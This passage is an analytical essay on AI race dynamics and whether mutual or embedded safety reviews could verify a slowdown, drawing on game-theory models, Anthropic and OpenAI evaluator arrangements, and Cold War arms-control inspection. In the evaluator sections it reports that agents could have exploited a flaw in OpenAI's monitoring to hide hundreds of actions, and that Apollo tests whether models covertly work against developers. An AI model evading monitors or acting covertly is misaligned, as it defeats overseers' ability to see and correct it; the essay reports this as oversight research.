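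Lower enmity reduces risk in every condition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. If a review revealed a lead of 0.2 but halved enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety level would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. But a successful review wouldn't necessarily lower enmity, which in the model is different from distrust. A company can be certain that its rival is honest and still lose a great deal if the rival wins.

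### Races that depend partly on luck

Close races are so dangerous in this model partly because the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m, which they call decisiveness, is how much a lead in score matters.

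If m is 0, the two states are equally likely to win the race, whatever their scores. Suppose their scores are equal and one state cuts its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, and to 88% if m is 20. The extra risk of disaster can be worth taking for the larger gain, but not for the smaller one.

Luck can therefore make even a tie fairly safe. When two states have equal capabilities and both know it, the payoffs in this model imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. If enmity (e) is 0.5, safety is complete when m is 4 or less, but the level falls to 0.4 when m is 10 and 0.2 when m is 20. It approaches zero, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, only as m rises and luck disappears.

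Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure can have opposing effects: rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Disclosure is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once m passes 6. That threshold applies only to those values, and the harm from disclosure doesn't keep growing beyond it. If luck plays no part in who wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% at the same values, with or without disclosure.

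The practical question, then, is how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody is sure which efforts will pay off, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one or a race is near its end. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it then increased funding enormously.

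They also suggest that people who expect rapid progress probably believe decisiveness is high. In 2023, they warned against hype about language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that these estimates have fallen quickly in recent years and that many people now expect it within a decade. If beliefs about speed are a good guide to decisiveness, disclosure looks riskier now than it did in 2023.

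In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster, which doesn't fit an industry where several companies run powerful AI systems at once. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's safety level too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

### Two Cold War examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical races, including two between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans knew about the Soviet satellite program but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made the delayed American project a priority again, and the United States put up its first satellite four months later. In this case, learning that the race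 was close led the Americans to speed up.

Everyone could see Sputnik, and some of the pressure on Eisenhower probably came from public alarm. A confidential review would be less likely to cause such alarm, but a company's board or investors could put similar pressure on its executives if they heard that a rival was slightly ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The Americans couldn't check this, and their Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented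 the race.

Their own figures give some reason to doubt that fear of a Soviet lead was the main cause of the American missile build-up. The arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after Washington had learned that it was ahead. If fear had been the main cause, the build-up should have slowed by then. A missile build-up is also a race for numbers, whereas both models are about who finishes a new technology first. The two cases show that information can push a race in either direction, but they can't show which effect is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

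### Races without a finish line

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say information might play a different role where states can make agreements and adjust to each other's behavior.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race of this kind. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. While the more capable company is ahead of the safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits permanently. Until then, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and there is no finish line or single prize.

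If the risk is low compared with the profits, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they pace themselves. In between, either outcome is possible. When the companies pace themselves, the leader stops a certain distance ahead of the safety research while the follower catches up, and companies that are level can advance together as fast as the safety research does. A tie can therefore be stable and safe, although in *Racing to the Precipice* it leads to certain disaster.

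Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Suppose safety research advances at half of full speed and one company secretly stops pacing itself. If its rival finds out after six months, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If a review exposes it after one month, the lead is only about two weeks. Disclosing capabilities makes secret racing less rewarding here, which is the strongest theoretical reply to Armstrong and colleagues.

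*Racing to Ruin (2026)* reaches a similar result for companies deciding when to stop development. If the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first. The paper points out that this problem doesn't arise in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because that model has no time dimension.

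But even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. At intermediate levels of risk, both companies may race because each expects the other to, and at low levels they race however well they can observe each other. The model also leaves out the possibility of a breakthrough that settles the race permanently. A company that believes its next AI model will be such a breakthrough is closer to the situation Armstrong and colleagues describe, and learning that a rival is close behind could make it less careful. How people and companies respond in practice is an empirical question, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied in the laboratory.

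A review may also fail to show clearly who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often imprecise. After reviewing each other, two companies could both conclude they were ahead, or both conclude they were behind.

### Openness about safety, capability and goals

These models treat disclosure as a single choice, but a company can disclose some things and withhold others. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers several kinds of openness separately.

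Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques and risk analyses is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, where they get more objective feedback. A reviewer from a rival company could provide this outside view.

Openness about capabilities helps governments and others prepare for what is coming, and may lead to more investment in safety where the risks are greatest. But Bostrom also notes, citing the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that this openness could make the race worse even if it reveals nothing that would help a rival design an AI.

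Bostrom generally welcomes openness about goals, values and how a company governs itself. A company that believes it would still benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. In the model, this lowers enmity. Bostrom suggests that companies could strengthen the effect by owning shares in each other, running joint research projects or promising to collaborate.

Bostrom worries more about sharing scientific findings and source code, because it makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, companies differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can build models near the frontier. Sharing may do less harm early on, because the information would probably spread anyway before the final stage of the race. A company could start out open and become secretive later, but if its rivals expect this, its openness won't convince them that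 it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

These distinctions favor a review that covers safety techniques, risk analysis and governance but leaves out test scores and training methods. Without access to training, though, such a review would do little to verify a slowdown.

### Leaking methods

Even if the companies already know exactly who is ahead, a review can make the race closer by revealing how the leader builds its models. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the follower has 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The lead of 0.5 is just large enough for the leader to take every precaution. During a review, the follower learns a training technique that raises its capability to 0.7. The lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

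If the review had raised both companies' capabilities by the same amount, the lead and the risk would have stayed the same. But reciprocal access doesn't ensure equal gains, because a company that is behind usually has more to learn than the leader does.

Bostrom argues that some safety mechanisms may be possible to build only once the rest of an AI system is finished. Suppose this final work takes six months. A company that is nine months ahead can finish it and still be in front. But if a reviewer from a rival company learns enough to save the rival five months, the lead shrinks to four months, and the leader can't finish the work without falling behind. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a model less effective, such as those that slow it down a lot.

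A leak may also bring more companies into the dangerous part of the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it will use the technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore create a new danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider performance gap raises the risk when enmity is high, so a leak that narrowed the gap between bitter rivals might make the race safer.

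Leaks could also weaken the incentive to race, though an occasional leak during a review is less likely to slow anyone down than a rule that forced all AI developers to share their discoveries. Bostrom discusses an old argument in economics that companies invest less in new ideas if others can copy them freely. Such a rule might slow progress for this reason, but it would also save developers from duplicating each other's work, and Bostrom finds no general answer about which effect is larger. After an occasional leak, the rival gains from one discovery, but both companies can still expect to profit from their next one.

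A leaked safety method can make everyone better off. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces a team's performance by one unit. If a shared technique halved that loss for both companies, the leader could double its safety level to Δ/(0.5e). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, its safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

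Reviewers may find it hard to learn about a company's safety methods without also learning about the methods that make its models capable. To judge whether a company monitors its models properly during training, for example, a reviewer may need to know a good deal about how the training works. The company might limit what the reviewer sees or use an information barrier, but it would then depend on those limits to protect its lead.

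## The case for outside evaluators instead of rivals

A company that fears what a competitor's reviewers might learn could use outside evaluators instead. These evaluators don't build rival models, so what they see doesn't help them compete. They could also tell a competitor that the company has slowed down without explaining how its models work. But the competitor would then have to trust both the evaluator and the terms of access the company gave it.

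### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's plan, published in September, has three steps. Every frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models behave as intended during and after training. Their access would be ongoing, because a company could otherwise change course the day after an inspection ended.

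Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has since explained that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that AI companies have so far chosen their own examiners, which banks don't do.

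A law could change that. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A legal requirement would appeal to a company deciding whether to hold back mainly because it could cover competitors that would never volunteer.

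### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic named Faculty in September, it was still deciding what the evaluators could see and how they would report it.

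The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, goes further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

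METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review.

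### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, on terms that differ a good deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect this. The team can see source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material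 for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavorable.

Apollo will publish two reports. Its terms, which thezvi quotes, allow OpenAI to request redactions, even of the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

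METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities for that work. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success.) METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, another evaluation group, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs after training, and can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. The two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This arrangement looks a lot like contract work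 to thezvi.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, objected to these terms. According to thezvi, they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants and that it retreats from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already committed to employee-like access. The reported reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi thinks the dismissals, fair or not, could make the remaining staff more cautious with outsiders.

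Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made related complaints in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. This gives assessors a way around some of the limits, but it doesn't answer the objection about hiding things, because each request still goes to OpenAI.

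### Secrets and editorial control

Companies fear leaks from outside evaluators too. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

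Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

An evaluator that works for several developers could pass information between them, even if it has no model of its own to improve. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture for this reason, and that METR researchers outside the embedded team can't see the team's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a similar restriction on its own evaluation platform, where researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorized to access. METR's *Updates* nevertheless lists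 two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for access to public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Barring people from working at two companies at once would make leaks less likely, but it would also make the reports less useful for coordinating a slowdown. Nobody would have seen both companies from the inside during the same period, so nobody could say with confidence that the two had met the same standard.

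### Can a rival rely on a report it did not write?

In the earlier example, 90% of honest companies and 30% of cheats passed the review. A pass raised a developer's confidence that its rival was honest from 1/2 to 3/4, above the 2/3 it needed to hold back. Suppose an outside evaluator carries out an equally good review, but the developer reads only the published version, and the rival can remove some failures from it without a trace. A company then appears clean if it passed or if it failed and hid the failure.

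| Share of failures hidden | Honest companies that look clean | Cheats that look clean | Chance that a clean-looking company is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 25% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 66% |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Once a company can hide more than about 23% of failures, a clean report no longer justifies restraint, even though the inspection is as good as before. If the evaluator can disclose where it had to make important cuts, the reader can treat a report without them as worth the full 75%. METR's right to criticize Anthropic's redactions could therefore matter more to a competitor than a modest increase in access.

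Evaluators haven't always had that right. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks last summer testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

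Sometimes an evaluator vouches for the redactions instead. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, it read both the full and redacted versions and found the cuts justified on balance. This helps a competitor that trusts METR, but METR was judging whether the public version gave a fair account of the risk. A competitor deciding whether to slow down wants to know how much computing power the company is using and what it is training. Anthropic counts these among the commercially sensitive details it can't make public, so a redaction that is fair to the public might still remove information the competitor needs.

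A company may also be able to withdraw from a review before the evaluator publishes anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which could have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. Silent exits don't reduce the value of a published pass, but they make silence harder to interpret, which matters most between companies that already trust each other. Suppose a developer is 80% confident in its rival, half of all companies never undergo a review, and every company that fails one quietly withdraws. Hearing nothing lowers the developer's confidence to about 72%, so it continues to hold back. An announced failure would have lowered it to 36%, and the developer would have stopped holding back. A company that cheats could therefore withdraw quietly and keep benefiting from its rival's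 restraint.

Narrow scope is probably a bigger problem than either redactions or silent exits. If a company and its evaluator agree in advance on which training run to examine, a company that cheats can race in a different run and pass as often as an honest one. A competitor could read an entirely accurate report and learn nothing about the company's pace. METR's assessment at OpenAI covers a single run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. The assessments therefore give a competitor very little evidence of restraint, however much they reveal about misaligned models.

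METR's brief at Anthropic includes company practices, so it comes closer to what a competitor would need. But six people can read only so much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Money alone may not fix this. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising,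 according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Evaluators who depend on the company

A competitor would also want to know who pays for the evaluation. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Faculty does excellent work, a competitor can't easily tell whether commercial ties influenced a favorable finding.

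METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and free use of their models. In 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to examine their systems. METR is unusually frank about this in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which says that the need to keep good relationships with companies affected both the exercise's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These decisions may all have been sound, but a competitor can't check whether they were.

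METR's publications give some reassurance. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR and Redwood also disclosed that agents could have exploited a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. METR's favorable findings are more informative because it sometimes publishes unfavorable ones. The terms of its work with developers have also improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

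### Seeing for oneself

Direct mutual review avoids most of these doubts about outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, each using its own internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise: OpenAI Safety Tests* (2025). Anthropic didn't have to wonder whether an evaluator had softened the results for OpenAI's models, because its own staff had produced them.

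But a competitor is unlikely to get the access that METR has. If Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR because METR's staff might also work for other companies, it is very unlikely to show that architecture to OpenAI. A rival can realistically either see a little directly or read a filtered account of much more. The filtered account is probably more useful for checking a slowdown, since tests of a finished product can't detect a hidden training run.

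Outside evaluators can also withhold information about where companies stand in the race. METR says that in the *Frontier Risk Report* it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This precaution is sensible if the leader becomes less careful on learning that the race is close. It is less helpful to a company that has promised to match its competitors' protections, as Anthropic has under some conditions, because that company needs to compare safeguards.

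An evaluator could avoid this by reporting only whether each company met a common standard, and telling both at the same time, so that each knew the other had passed. Work on such standards has begun. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four AI Assurance Levels from AVERI, an organization that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. If every report included its level, a competitor could at least tell a deep audit from a shallow one.

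### Inspection without penalties

Even a thorough, fully published report doesn't settle what happens to a company that fails the review. Embedded evaluators can describe a broken promise, but they can't fine the company or stop its training. The White House Accord carries no penalties either, and it doesn't specify how independent reviews should work. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank examiner reports to an authority that can act on the findings.

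In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race while the other holds back. If a report leads to no penalty, the honest company mainly learns from it that it has been losing ground.

Published findings can still reach people who have the power to punish. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But that case concerns safety failures, and a court would have much less basis for acting against a company that followed every safety rule but broke a voluntary promise to slow down.

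## What inspection between rivals achieved in arms control

By the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors were visiting each other's military exercises, missile bases and nuclear test sites, and their governments were cutting back their weapons. Supporters of mutual safety review hope AI developers can do something similar. But both changes may have happened because relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, in which case inspection contributed less to the cuts. The order of events offers some evidence, as do cases where rivals had restraint without inspection or inspection without restraint.

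### Helsinki and Stockholm

In 1975, the United States, Canada and almost every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act, agreeing to announce large military exercises in advance so that nobody would mistake one for the start of an invasion. The commitment was political, not legal, and included no inspections. In 1986, the same 35 countries agreed to much stricter terms in Stockholm. The table is based on the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

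| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation above 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | A year's notice above 40,000 troops, two years' above 75,000 |
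| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allowed a country that doubted another's compliance to request an inspection of a particular area. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four people within 36 hours. The team then had 48 hours to inspect the area by land or air. The host could dispute the reasons for the request, but it couldn't delay the visit.

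No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. Hosts could also keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, so inspectors could check the size of an exercise without learning how a tank worked.

These terms did little to restrict what armies could do, since a country could still hold an exercise of any size if it planned far enough ahead. Compliance seems to have been good. A British defense minister said that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the agreement (Hansard, 1989), while the Warsaw Pact complained that NATO countries were avoiding the rules. The number of exercises large enough to require notice fell from 30 in 1986 to 17 planned for 1987, partly because West Germany kept many of its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops. Smaller exercises are a form of restraint,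 but they also let an army train without giving notice. An AI developer could likewise split up its training runs to stay below a reporting threshold.

The journal article *Accord at Stockholm* argued that the agreement reduced the already remote risk of a surprise attack, because no country could now mass its forces without facing questions and an inspection. Lars-Erik Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, thinks there were too few inspections for this to be their main value. Lundin sees them as a breakthrough in principle that gave countries confidence in each other's intention to comply. Military leaders in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted them.

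The timing suggests that political change led to the agreement on inspection. The talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress until Gorbachev had been in power for about a year. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection only in late summer 1986, weeks before the deadline. Its chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told reporters that the agreement "never would have happened at all without the new leadership," according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

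### The INF Treaty

Fifteen months later, in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the middle of 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and returned to former bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each country could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Their work was easier because the treaty banned the missiles completely. If it had allowed 500, inspectors would have needed to find more than 500 to prove a violation, but under a ban a single missile was enough. For the same reason, a complete halt to AI training might be easier to verify than a slowdown.

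The INF Treaty is the best evidence that inspection helps produce restraint. The Stockholm agreement had set a precedent for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* notes that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep in its territory. The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. It probably would not have done so without inspections, because doubts about verification had already helped hold up another treaty for more than a decade.

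### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty led to the closest Cold War parallel to companies testing each other's models. The treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists traveled to each other's test sites and measured each other's explosions to show that they could verify the limit.

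The limit was lenient. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. After the limit took effect in 1976, both countries said they were observing it, even though the Senate hadn't approved it.

The argument was over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal. The Americans had known of this problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

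In 1977, the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed to correct for the difference, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. As a result, tests near the limit could look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. Evernden and Marsh also blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987). The Soviet Union had complaints too, and by the late 1980s the two countries had about 160 claims of cheating on file in Geneva, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996).

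Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at up to 300 kilotons without detection. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It was about as likely to measure 600 or above, so a country planning to cheat couldn't rely on errors in its favor.

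Combining independent methods would also have reduced the uncertainty. If each of n methods is accurate to within a factor of K, their average is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). For example, averaging three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives a result accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. This works only if the methods don't share errors, as is also true of combining two different safety reviews.

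The Reagan administration preferred a technique called CORRTEX, which required access to the other country's test site. Scientists lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, agreed that remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough for effective verification. But in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well as CORRTEX.

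The two governments began planning the joint experiment in September 1987. In January 1988, a team of twenty became the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet delegation visited Nevada the same month. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, American workers staged a cable-wrapping demonstration just for the visitors and showed them a trailer full of CORRTEX equipment.

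The Americans set off the first explosion in Nevada on August 17, and the Soviets set off the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. At each site, the visitors measured the explosion with their own cables and instruments, and the hosts measured it too. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview* that he had worried the American device would fail in front of the Soviet visitors.

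Both countries also worried about giving away secrets. A clever measurement could reveal the timing of events inside the explosion, and therefore something about the weapon's design. But a CORRTEX reading is hard to interpret without details of the setup, because in a typical test, an error of one meter in the distance between the device and the cable could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. Negotiators later spent a long time discussing the size of the canister that would hide the device's design. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade*, and Hecker thought his own conversations with the visitors were worth millions to American intelligence.

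In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet scientists measured it at 140 using the seismic method that American officials had dismissed. Neither government treated the CORRTEX result as a violation, because it was within CORRTEX's known margin of error. Two AI companies reviewing each other would need a similar tolerance for error.

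### From the experiment to ratification

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Negotiators spent the next two years writing detailed verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. By then, the Bush administration had stopped alleging "likely" violations. Hecker values the experiment highly but thinks events had made the treaty irrelevant by that time.

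van der Vink and Paine see the whole exercise as a detour. The Soviet Union had stopped testing for nineteen months from August 1985 and offered to make this permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan declined. CORRTEX could only measure tests that a country had announced in advance, so it was useless for detecting secret tests under a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues considered this an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX helped them put off demands for a ban. When Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, his administration insisted on an undefined period of implementation before it would consider any tighter limits.

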